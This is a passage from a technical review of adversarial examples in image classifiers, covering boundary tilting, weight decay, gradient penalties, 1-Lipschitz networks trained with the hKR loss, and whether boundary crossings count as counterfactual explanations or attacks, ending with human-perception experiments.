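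The constant b′ cancels because the classes are the same size. The tilting angle θ is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line from i to j, so it is 0° for the nearest-centroid classifier.

Suppose the centroids are at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and the boundary passes through their midpoint. The first coordinate separates the classes, and the second is 0 for every training picture.

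| Tilting angle | Average distance to the boundary | Mirror image of the centroid (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | (−5, 0) |
| 80° | 0.87 | (4.70, −1.71) |
| 89° | 0.087 | (5.00, −0.17) |

All three classifiers label the training pictures identically, because those pictures differ only in the first coordinate. Without tilt, reflecting one class's average picture across the boundary gives the other class's average picture. With a tilt of 89°, the reflection is almost the same as the original picture, with a small change in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes.

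Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary does change some labels, but the number can be tiny. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. The two classifiers would have nearly the same test accuracy, although one has a boundary several times closer to the data.

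Because b′ cancels in the average, shifting the boundary without tilting it does not change the adversarial distance, even if both classes end up on the same side. A large adversarial distance is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the classifier is also accurate.

### Why training tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white pictures with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new pictures. An SVM with suitable regularisation ignored most of the corrupted pictures and tilted by only about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM separated all the training pictures, including the corrupted ones. Its boundary tilted by about 87°, and its adversarial perturbations became faint, fine-grained and meaningless, much like GoogLeNet's.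 The classifier was still linear, and the pictures had the same number of pixels as before.

They sort adversarial examples into three types by comparing the classifier's tilt with that of the most accurate linear classifier. If several linear classifiers tie for most accurate, they use the one with the least tilt.

- Type 0 examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier, which has no tilt.
- Type 1 examples affect classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate one. Some tilt may be the price of better accuracy.
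- Type 2 examples affect classifiers that tilt further than that. Another classifier would be at least as accurate and have weaker adversarial examples.

People can judge all three types to be model defects, but only the last type can disappear without reducing accuracy.

### How weight decay changes the loss

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves a linear boundary where it is, so weight decay must work by changing what the rest of the training loss rewards. A linear classifier's score is its distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of its weight vector, s(x) = ‖w‖·d(x). An SVM uses the hinge loss, which for one picture is

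$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \|w\|\,y\,d(x)\big).$$

A correctly classified picture adds nothing to this loss once its distance from the boundary exceeds 1/‖w‖. If ‖w‖ is 5, only misclassified pictures and those within 0.2 of the boundary add to the loss. If weight decay reduces ‖w‖ to 0.1, every picture within 10 of the boundary does. A correctly classified picture at distance 2 then has a loss of 0.8, which training can still reduce by moving the boundary farther away.

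With very large weights, training mostly reduces the distance by which misclassified pictures lie on the wrong side, so a few noisy pictures can determine the tilt. With very small weights, every training picture contributes to the loss, and the average loss becomes 1 − ‖w‖·d_adv. For a given ‖w‖, training can lower this loss only by increasing the adversarial distance d_adv, which turns the boundary towards that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Tanay and Griffin show that logistic regression, another common linear classifier, behaves the same way at both extremes.

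They trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per class and 81 regularisation strengths between 10⁻¹ and 10⁷. The weakest regularisation gave the lowest training error and the strongest gave the largest adversarial distance, while test error was lowest in between. Under weak regularisation, the boundary tilted much more for digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 7s and 9s, than for easy pairs such as 0s and 1s. At the strongest setting, some classifiers, including the one for 1s and 8s, were close to useless because the boundary had a good angle but was in the wrong place.

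In the earlier experiments on 3s and 7s, the boundary tilted by about 4° under the strongest of seven regularisation settings, and the weight vector looked like the difference between the two average digits. As regularisation weakened, the weights first took on other broad patterns, and test error fell. Beyond the best setting, test error rose again and the weights came to resemble random noise. The tilt was about 83° at the weakest setting. The mirror image of a 3 across the boundary also moved steadily closer to the original as regularisation weakened.

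Weight decay had this effect only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel to have the same variance before training, the SVM's test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, but the boundary tilted by about 86°. An attacker could then change the label by altering pixels near the edge of the picture that were not part of the digit. Rescaling makes a rarely used pixel as important to the classifier as one in the middle of the digit, so penalising large weights no longer protects against small changes to that pixel. Tanay and Griffin treat the resulting adversarial examples as type 2, which is doubtful by their own definition because the greater tilt came with better accuracy.

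### LeNet with weak and strong decay

A deep network's boundary is curved, so no single angle describes its tilt. Near any given picture, though, the network's score is roughly the distance to the boundary times the length of the score's gradient. This length corresponds to ‖w‖ in a linear classifier, and weight decay tends to reduce it.

Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits. The copies differed only in their weight decay coefficient, which was 10⁻⁴ in one and 10⁻¹ in the other. After 50 passes through the training set, the network with stronger weight decay had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other. Its training and test errors were about equal, a sign of less overfitting, and its filters (the small weight patterns it applies across the image) were smoother.

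They then attacked one example of each digit, turning 0 into 1, 1 into 2 and so on up to 9 into 0. Weight decay makes a network's scores smaller and its probabilities less extreme, which could by itself make a confident attack seem harder. They therefore rescaled each network's scores so that its median confidence on the test pictures was 0.95, and continued each attack until confidence in the target digit reached that same typical level. The strongly regularised network needed larger perturbations, and these looked more meaningful, changing the strokes in ways that suited the new digit.

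This is the clearest evidence that ordinary weight decay can make crossings more sensible, but it is slight. It consists of ten digits and one training run per setting, and Tanay and Griffin judged the pictures by eye. They did not ask other people to name the altered digits, so nobody knows how often the classifier's new label was correct. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried a related penalty on a different digit network and found that any coefficient small enough to allow successful training had no regularising benefit.

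Tanay and Griffin add that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as networks become more non-linear. The experiment with rescaled pixels suggests a possible reason. Most layers of a deep network take features computed by earlier layers as input, and a small weight on a feature offers little protection if a tiny change to the pixels can alter that feature a lot.

Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that the adversarial examples of deep networks also come from overfitting. Two findings make it hard to accept overfitting as the main cause. First, perturbations often transfer to networks trained on different pictures, which would not contain the same chance patterns. Second, when Stutz and colleagues gave standard networks far more training data, ordinary attacks succeeded almost as often as before. A deep network's boundary could instead lie close to the data because the network relies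 on faint patterns that predict the class. Regularisation would then remove useful evidence as well as noise, which would probably reduce accuracy.

### Penalising the gradient directly

A gradient penalty limits a network's sensitivity to its pixels without going through the weights. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived one from the attacker's problem. For a small perturbation r, the loss is approximately L(x) + r·∇L(x). Among all perturbations of L2 norm σ, the one that points along the gradient increases this the most, by σ times the gradient's length. Training against the worst perturbation is therefore roughly the same as minimising

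$$L(x) + \sigma\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2.$$

The same argument yields the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues if an L-infinity limit replaces the L2 limit, so adversarial training with a single small step is closely related to a gradient penalty. The penalty also reduced test error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.78% for one MNIST network and from 12.93% to 12.28% for a CIFAR-10 network.

Lyu and colleagues were also early to argue that perturbations have a visible meaning. Using a network trained on MNIST, they computed a perturbation of L2 norm 1 for each of ten digits. The altered digits looked unchanged, and the perturbations viewed alone made little sense even when magnified ten times. But when they added the magnified perturbations to the digits, the 2 lost its bottom right corner and looked like a 7, the 3 grew towards an 8, and the 6 lost one stroke and gained another to become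 a 5. The 0, 1 and 9 stayed clear, and the other four became blurred. Lyu and colleagues concluded that the pictures were "morphed into other classes in a very minimal form", and that models are more sensitive to such changes than people are.

If that is right, a perturbation can move an input in a sensible direction and still cross the boundary far too early. A 2 that has moved a tenth of the way towards a 7 is still a 2 to a human reader, so a network that classifies it as a 7 has made a mistake, even though it has responded to the right kind of evidence. The distance to the boundary therefore matters as much as the direction. Lyu and colleagues measured that distance for single-layer classifiers with three strengths of regularisation. As regularisation increased, the average minimal perturbation rose from 0.27 to 0.47 and then 1.27, while the error rate on clean digits rose from 6.0% to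 6.3% and then 8.9%.

### Stronger penalties on CIFAR-10

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) pushed gradient penalties much further in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. They penalized the gradients of the class scores rather than those of the loss. For each training picture, they selected one class at random, squared the rate at which that class's score changes with each pixel, averaged the squares and multiplied by a strength ψ. This penalty would be much the same as weight decay in a single-layer network, but the two differ in a deep network.

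They measured robustness by plotting accuracy against the size of the attack and taking the area between that curve and the accuracy of random guessing. This area is larger if a network starts out more accurate or stays accurate under larger attacks. They also calculated a version based on how large an attack must be to lower the correct class's probability to chance, which is 10% for ten classes. This version is less sensitive to easily confused pairs of classes, such as cars and trucks. The networks in the table had no adversarial training.

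| Penalty strength ψ | Accuracy on clean pictures | Area, until the label changes | Area, until the correct class falls to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| 0.55 | 92.5% | 0.0022 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 0.0039 | 0.0048 |
| 30 | 90.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0080 |
| 220 | 84.5% | 0.0083 | 0.0135 |
| 12,000 | 56.5% | 0.0110 | 0.0347 |

Raising the penalty strength to 4 tripled robustness without reducing accuracy, but accuracy fell at higher strengths. Woods and colleagues report that many perturbations still looked like random noise at a strength of 220, but looked like deliberate changes to the objects at 12,000. At 12,000, the network misclassified more than 40% of clean pictures. Replacing its activation function with a smoother one recovered part of the lost accuracy, raising it to 78.0% at the same strength.

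They also compared four networks of the same basic design to separate the effects of their regularisation and adversarial training. One network used neither method, two used a different one each, and one used both. For a CIFAR-10 picture, they computed perturbations of a fixed size, equivalent to an L2 norm of about 8.3, that raised the score for a chosen class as much as possible. The perturbations for the network with neither method looked like static. With adversarial training alone, some recognisable features began to appear, but the perturbations for "car" and "cat" looked much alike. Both networks with the regularisation produced clear features of the chosen class.

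Adversarial training was therefore not necessary for recognisable changes. The networks were not equally constrained, so the comparison does not show that the regularisation is better at producing them. The network with adversarial training alone had 87.4% accuracy and a robustness area of 0.0107, while the one that also used regularisation had 68.4% and 0.0197. A larger training budget might have made the first network's perturbations clearer as well. The regularised networks also had other modifications, including the smoother activation function, so the gradient penalty may not be the only cause of the recognisable changes.

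The perturbations in this comparison were also much larger than the smallest ones that changed the label. Even in the most robust networks, those minimal perturbations were still very small, though they visibly strengthened some features, such as a car door. Woods and colleagues say an ideal network's boundary would lie where the picture is truly ambiguous, and their networks did not achieve this.

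Woods and colleagues use the larger perturbations as counterfactual explanations. For example, they gave a picture of a sandwich to a regularised network trained on another photo collection. The change towards "donut" turned a wrinkle in the bun into a hole, and the change towards "horse" added legs. Such changes can also expose a network's mistakes. For a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, the perturbation that most increased the "cat" score darkened the body and nearly erased the face. They conclude that the network had not learned to recognise a cat's face in that position. The explanation is useful because it accurately reflects how the network scores the picture, even though a person would not think the change made the picture more like a cat.

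A gradient penalty flattens the classifier's scores at the training images, but the scores may still change abruptly a short distance away. Adversarial training partly fixes this problem, so Woods and colleagues combined the two methods.

### Smoothness and orientation

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, argue that limiting sensitivity makes crossings more recognisable only if the boundary is also suitably oriented. They start from the same approximation as Lyu and colleagues, which splits the adversarial training loss into the ordinary loss L(x) and a gradient term. The ordinary loss orients the boundary so that it separates the classes, and the gradient term smooths the scores around the training pictures. Both are needed, because an attacker cannot work out from smoothness alone which direction leads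 to the other class.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several copies of a ResNet-18. Each attack began with random noise and took 2,048 steps towards a chosen class, with no limit on the total change. Helland and VanHoudnos then looked at the results:

- The standard network mostly produced unrecognisable patterns, although a few, such as the bird, made sense to someone who already knew the target.
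- A network trained by defensive distillation, which smooths a network by training it on the softened outputs of another, did somewhat better, but most targets were still hard to identify.
- Networks with gradient penalties produced recognisable parts, such as tyres, antler-like shapes and a ship's mast.
- Adversarially trained networks produced the most recognisable pictures, including a striking dog, deer and truck.

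Another network was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between outputs on clean and perturbed pictures. At an ordinary penalty weight of 6, it was the most robust network tested, but its pictures were less recognisable than those of the other adversarially trained networks. At a weight of 10,000, the network classified every input as "ship". It was perfectly smooth and no attack could change its label, but its gradients contained no information about any class.

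The all-ship network is proof that smoothness is not enough, but only in an extreme case, because a network that always gives the same answer has no boundary to orient. The distilled network is a more informative test, but the evidence from it is mixed. Helland and VanHoudnos say that distillation does not orient the boundary as adversarial training does, yet they attribute the slightly clearer pictures to some orientation carried over from the original network. They never measure orientation separately, so almost any result could fit the theory. They also judged all the pictures themselves. In addition, an unlimited attack on random noise is a different task from a small change to a photograph.

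The tilting angle would define "orientation" more exactly, at least for linear classifiers. Helland and VanHoudnos cite a result from Ilyas and colleagues that, for two normally distributed classes with opposite averages, adversarial training favours a boundary roughly perpendicular to the line between the averages. Strong weight decay does the same in an SVM. A perturbation that crosses such a boundary moves towards the average of the other class.

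The average of a class includes whatever commonly appears with the object. When Helland and VanHoudnos pushed robust networks towards "horse", the resulting pictures often included a rider. They estimate that about 20% of the horse pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set have one.

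## Networks built so that an attack moves towards the other class

Limiting a network's sensitivity smooths its scores but does not determine the boundary's orientation. In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) proposed a training loss that does. They took it from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with as little movement as possible. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) went further, arguing that following such a network's gradient to the boundary gives a counterfactual explanation rather than an adversarial attack, because the image moves towards the other class.

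### The cheapest way to move one class onto another

Imagine that each picture of one class is a small heap of sand and each picture of the other class is a hole of the same size. A transport plan assigns every heap to a hole, or divides it among several, and its cost is the average distance the sand travels. The lowest possible cost is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the classes, which has two equivalent formulas:

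$$W(P_+, P_-) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\|x-z\|_2 = \max_{f}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_+}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_-}[f(z)]\Big).$$

Here P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the two classes, and π is a transport plan that pairs each x with a partner z. The maximum is over all scores f that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning they change no faster than their input.

The second formula cannot exceed the first. A 1-Lipschitz score differs between x and z by at most the distance between them, so the gap between the two classes' average scores is at most the average distance travelled. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that the best score makes the two formulas equal. That score must then fall by exactly ‖x − z‖ from each x to its partner z, so it falls at the fastest permitted rate along the whole straight line between them.

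Such a score can serve as a classifier if positive values stand for one class and negative values for the other. For a linear score whose weight vector has length 1, the gap between the two classes' average scores is twice the adversarial distance of Tanay and Griffin, so maximising the gap gives the boundary the same orientation as the nearest-centroid classifier's. The resulting classifier can also be as inaccurate as the nearest-centroid one. Serrurier and colleagues tried this method on two interlocking crescents of points, and accuracy was poor even though the crescents are easy to separate. The formula's value rises as the averages move apart, even if the scores of the two classes still overlap.

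### The hKR loss term by term

Their remedy is the hinge-regularised Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, or hKR loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_-}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_+}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big].$$

The label y is +1 or −1, and f must be 1-Lipschitz.

- The first two terms are the second Wasserstein formula with its sign reversed. Training lowers them by raising the positive class's average score and lowering the negative class's.
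- The last term is the hinge loss again, now with an adjustable margin m, the score that a picture needs on its correct side to add nothing.
- The number λ sets the price of a margin violation. In most of the 2021 experiments, λ was 50 and m was 1.

When the classes are equal in size and the margin is wide enough to include every picture, a hinge loss alone gives the same weak classifier as the first two terms, much as very strong weight decay did with a support vector machine. The hKR loss keeps both rewards.

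The hinge term also changes the transport problem. With n training pictures in each class, an ordinary transport plan moves exactly 1/n of the mass from each picture. With the hinge term, the plan can move anywhere from 1/n to (1 + λ)/n, so it can give more weight to pairs that lie close together, which are the hardest to classify.

This all depends on the network staying within the 1-Lipschitz limit. Serrurier and colleagues enforce the limit by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Layers scaled this way could still shrink most directions, and a stack of such layers would produce a nearly flat score. The optimal score has a gradient of length 1, so the researchers also adjust the matrices to preserve lengths as far as possible and use an activation function that preserves length because it only sorts values. For convolutional layers,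 the scaling factor is a good estimate rather than a strict bound, so the guarantee for convolutional networks is approximate.

### Where the gradient points

In 2022, Serrurier and colleagues proved two results about the score that minimises the hKR loss. The first concerns direction. If x belongs to the positive class and z is its transport partner, then almost surely

$$z = x - t\,\nabla f(x), \qquad \|\nabla f(x)\|_2 = 1, \qquad t = \|x - z\|_2.$$

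In words, stepping against the gradient leads straight to a member of the other class. The second result locates the boundary. If the classes are far enough apart, the nearest boundary point is

$$x_\delta = x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

The proof follows the line from x to z, along which the score falls by 1 for every unit of distance. The score starts at the positive value f(x) and ends at zero or below, because the classifier labels z correctly, so it reaches zero after a distance of f(x). No boundary point is nearer, because a 1-Lipschitz score cannot fall from f(x) to zero over a shorter distance. The formula is the first step of DeepFool for a gradient of length 1, so an attacker can reach the boundary in one step.

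The group's 2021 paper requires the gap between the classes to be more than twice the margin. The 2022 version requires only a gap of more than half the margin, which is too weak. Suppose one class is a single point at −1, the other is a single point at 1, and the margin is 3. The scores f(x) = x and f(x) = x + 1.5 then both have the lowest possible loss, but the second is positive at both points and so mislabels one of them.

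### An example on a line

Let the positive class be spread evenly over the interval from 2 to 3 and the negative class over −3 to −2, with classes of equal size and a margin of 2. The gap between them is 4, exactly twice the margin. This is just short of what the 2021 condition requires, but f(x) = x is still optimal. Every point scores at least 2 on its correct side, so the hinge term is zero. The average scores are 2.5 and −2.5, so the loss is −5. Any transport plan between the classes moves points an average distance of 5, so no 1-Lipschitz score can bring the first two terms of the loss below −5, and the hinge term is never negative.

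At the input 2.5, the score is 2.5 and the gradient is 1, so the nearest boundary point is 2.5 − 2.5 × 1 = 0. Moving there takes the input towards the other class, which lies to the left, but 0 is still at least 2 away from every member of either class. An attack that stops at −0.1 therefore changes the label but produces an input that belongs to neither class. To resemble the other class, the input has to move at least as far as −2. Doubling the step gives x − 2f(x)∇f(x) = −2.5, which is the middle of the other class and, again, Tanay and Griffin's mirror image.

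As with the digits of Lyu and colleagues, an attack can move towards the other class and cross the boundary without reaching a member of that class, because the boundary is 2.5 away and the nearest member is 4.5 away.

The theorem does not determine where each point goes either. One plan sends every x to x − 5, and another sends every x to −x. Both move points an average distance of 5, so both are optimal, but the first sends 3 to −2 and the second sends it to −3.

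### Eyeglasses, moustaches and zeros

Trained networks only approximate the optimum, so the theory needs testing on real pictures. In 2021, Serrurier and colleagues trained four networks of the same basic design to detect eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One had adversarial training, and the other three had the Lipschitz constraint with either a hinge loss, a cross-entropy loss or the hKR loss. The table gives their accuracy under two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small gradient steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.

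| Attack and L2 norm | Adversarial training | Lipschitz, hinge | Lipschitz, cross-entropy | Lipschitz, hKR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| PGD, 2 | 82.0% | 88.7% | 84.2% | 88.8% |
| PGD, 5 | 61.4% | 34.9% | 48.0% | 69.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 2 | 32.1% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 88.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 5 | 13.2% | 29.5% | 32.8% | 56.4% |

The hKR network has the highest accuracy in all four attacked rows, though its accuracy on clean pictures is two percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network's. Under attack, the adversarially trained network did better only against a one-step gradient method, scoring 83% at norm 5 while the hKR network scored 64%. Still, 56.4% is modest, because only 38% of the people in the test pictures wear glasses, and a program that always answered "no glasses" would score 62% under any attack.

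The rows also give a rough test of the theory, which says that both attacks should find the same perturbation at the exact optimum. Their results are almost the same at norm 2 but differ by 13 points at norm 5, so either the trained score is not quite optimal or PGD misses some of the crossings possible at that norm.

The group then used DeepFool to push faces just past each network's boundary. With adversarial training, the change was barely detectable. With the two Lipschitz networks other than hKR, it was easier to see but hard to interpret. On faces without glasses, the hKR network's perturbations put marks around the eyes and the top of the nose. On faces with glasses, they tended to erase them. All three Lipschitz networks had the same Lipschitz constraint, so the hKR network's clearer changes must come from its loss. Serrurier and colleagues describe the results as in between the two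 classes, as the example on the line would suggest. The changes became more meaningful when the group doubled the step.

In the 2022 experiments, Serrurier and colleagues moved inputs further past the boundary. They show MNIST digits that change into others along the gradient, such as a 0 that becomes a 5, but give no measurements for them. On CelebA, closed mouths open and moustaches appear when each face is moved by 5, 10 or 20 times f(x)∇f(x), although at the optimum a single such step reaches the boundary. In the example on the line, ten steps would move 2.5 to −22.5, far beyond both classes. Faces can evidently be moved further without leaving both classes, but a moustache that appears after ten steps is poor evidence of what the face looks like after one step, at the boundary.

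The effect on accuracy varied with the task. The network reached 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST, against 88.5% for an unconstrained network, and 96% in telling cats from dogs, against 98%. An earlier multi-class version of the hKR loss had reached only 72.2% on Fashion-MNIST, and the group acknowledges that the improvement came with a loss of robustness.

The group also calls its CelebA results comparable to the unconstrained network's, which overstates them. The constrained network, which had to detect 22 attributes, correctly identified 80% of faces with eyeglasses and 89% of those without. The unconstrained network's figures were 96% and nearly 100%. The constrained network detected 86% of moustaches, compared with 47% for the unconstrained network, but it also reported moustaches on 24% of faces without them. Because only 4% of the people have moustaches, about seven in eight of its moustache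 reports would be wrong.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the constrained ResNet-50 reached 67% accuracy and a larger version 70%, compared with 75% for the unconstrained network. Training constrained networks took three to six times as long.

Serrurier and colleagues also compared people's judgments with the networks' saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the classifier's score. In an earlier project called ClickMe, people had marked the important parts of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The comparison measured how closely each network's ranking of the pixels matched the human ranking, with 1 set to the level of agreement between two people. The constrained network scored 0.54 and its larger version 0.57. A standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one both scored 0.33, and a network trained specifically to match the human maps scored 0.44.

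The maps also describe the constrained network more accurately. When the researchers replaced groups of pixels with random values, the drop in the network's score had a correlation of 0.24 with those pixels' importance on the map. The correlation was 0.004 for the unconstrained network. In another test, on pictures of a digit next to a meaningless block, less than 1% of the constrained network's most important pixels lay in the block, compared with 44% for a standard network. An adversarially trained network did as well as the constrained one.

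These measures show where a network is sensitive. A saliency map uses the absolute size of the gradient and drops its sign, so it can highlight a dog's muzzle without showing whether the attack would make the muzzle more like a cat's. The map can therefore match people's judgments about where the evidence is even when the perturbation that crosses the boundary looks like nothing recognizable. This seems to have happened on ImageNet, where Serrurier and colleagues report that their network produced no significant counterfactual explanations. They suspect that a transport plan is hard to define for every pair among 1,000 classes.

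Lipschitz networks have since grown larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. For perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1, they improved certified robust accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. Certified robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly and for which provably no perturbation within the limit can change the label. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) also reports ImageNet results, with tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant and competitive accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, describes a narrowing gap between the robustness networks show in tests and the robustness their design guarantees.

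Certification guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain distance of an input, but it does not show what crossing the boundary means. The certified distance is only a lower limit on the true distance to the boundary. *LiST* (2026) therefore reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the true robust accuracy lies between them. At ImageNet's scale, the certified region is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by 0.0026, less than the smallest step that 8 bits can record. A perturbation that crosses the boundary just outside such a region could still be invisible.

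### Is it still an attack?

The claim that these crossings are no longer adversarial rests on earlier work that treats the transport partner of x as its counterfactual. In some cases, that partner matches the counterfactual a causal model would give. But there are several steps between the theorem and a trained network's output for a particular photograph.

The theorems describe the exact minimiser of the loss, and in 2021 Serrurier and colleagues said they did not assume their trained networks had found it. For any network, the 1-Lipschitz limit guarantees only that the boundary is at least |f(x)| away, and does not indicate the direction in which it lies.

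An input's partner may also be far away even when a closer member of the other class exists, because transport minimises the average distance over all pairs. For example, if two positive examples are at 0 and 4 and two negative ones are at 3 and 20, the ordinary plan with the smallest total distance pairs 0 with 3 and 4 with 20, for a total of 19. Pairing 4 with 3 would leave 0 paired with 20, for a total of 21. The example at 4 therefore gets a partner 16 away, although another member of that class is only 1 away. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that transport gives the smallest change on average, but not necessarily for each input.

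Pixel distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, an L2 norm of at most 4.5. Shifting a vertical white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a norm of 6.3, but leaves the digit the same. A plan that minimises pixel distance may therefore match a picture with a partner that changes its meaning rather than one that preserves everything else about it.

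The path to the other class also matters, because the points on a straight line between two photographs are weighted averages of them. If x shows a woman without glasses and is paired with a photograph of a man with glasses, the nearest boundary point is a faint double exposure of the two, and the perturbation changes the hair and background as well as adding glasses. The published CelebA perturbations are concentrated around the eyes, so the trained network seems to have learnt something more general than the exact plan between its training photographs. This makes the perturbations better explanations, but the theorem does not account for it.

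### Counterfactual explanation or adversarial example

Even if every step held, "explanation" and "attack" might not exclude each other. The search procedures are certainly no help in telling them apart. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared methods from both fields. A common way to find a counterfactual explanation is to minimise

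$$(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2^2,$$

where s is the desired score and λ now sets the price of distance. If the score is linear near x with weights w, the resulting perturbation is

$$\frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Set s to 0, the score at the boundary, and let λ shrink towards 0, and this becomes the DeepFool step.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested several methods on records about people, such as loan applicants and defendants, and ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings depended more on the type of search than on its purpose. Methods of the same type had average rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00, even when one was designed for explanation and the other for attack. The correlations between gradient-based methods and those that search with a generative model were 0.63 to 0.86. The researchers ask how a decision maker could distinguish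 an attack from an explanation, and whether companies that issue such explanations are teaching people to trick the companies' models.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the inputs mean to people. An applicant can understand "a salary €5,000 higher" as a reason, but not a list of 3,072 pixel changes. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that they can't be the same thing because counterfactuals can exist without adversarial examples. Nobody could fool a classifier that is right about every input that has a true label, so it would have no adversarial examples. Someone could still ask what would have made it answer "9" instead of "3" and receive a similar-looking 9 as a counterfactual.

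He defines a counterfactual as the input closest to the original, under a chosen distance metric, that gets a different label, whether or not that label is right. An adversarial example can be any input within a chosen distance ε of the original, but its new label must be wrong. The true label usually comes from human experts, so an input they cannot agree on has no true label and cannot be adversarial.

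Freiesleben requires the closest input because a more distant one may also change irrelevant features. Suppose an applicant learns that she would have got a loan if she had a higher salary and were a man. If the higher salary alone would have been enough, the explanation wrongly suggests that her sex was a cause of the refusal. He considers closeness less essential than misclassification, since a slightly more distant input may still be informative.

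Misclassification therefore distinguishes adversarial examples from harmless changes of label, but not from counterfactuals. Suppose the smallest change that makes a classifier detect glasses on a face is a faint shadow around the eyes, and people still see no glasses. The altered image is a counterfactual, because no smaller change would alter the label, and it is also adversarial, because the new label is wrong. Like the altered school bus, it accurately explains why the classifier gives a wrong answer.

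If people agree that the CelebA faces that moved ten steps now have moustaches, the new label is right and the faces are not adversarial examples. They are not counterfactuals either, because they are not the closest inputs that get that label. They would fit Freiesleben's looser term "contrastive explanation", which covers any differently labelled input presented in a way that people can understand.

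In the example on the line, whether a crossing counts as an error depends on how the correct label is decided. The score f(x) = x correctly classifies every input that the distribution can produce, so by that standard it has no adversarial examples. The distribution provides no labels between −2 and 2, so people have to judge those inputs. If they would still assign −0.1 to the positive class, the crossing at 0 is an error even though the input moved towards the other class. Serrurier and colleagues judged their altered faces themselves and did not ask other observers to label them.

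## What people see when adversarially trained networks change their answer

Paiton, Woods, Serrurier and their colleagues judged their own altered pictures, knowing which class the network now returned. Knowing that the network's answer is "car" makes it easier to see wheels on a boat. A fairer test uses observers who don't know what the attack was meant to do. Such tests have given very different results for perturbations from standard networks and those from adversarially trained networks.

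### A 63-millisecond glimpse

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each. A burst of random black and white patterns followed each photograph to interrupt further processing. People then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

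The perturbations came from an attack on ten standard networks at once. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, which is enough to notice but leaves the object easy to recognise.

A visible perturbation might cause errors just by spoiling the picture, so the experiment had two controls. In one, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels from two test networks, whereas the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. In the other control, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog".

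When neither label was right, people chose the attack's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. When one label was right, most people made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the upside-down one: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and group sizes, apparently based on the same data, in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

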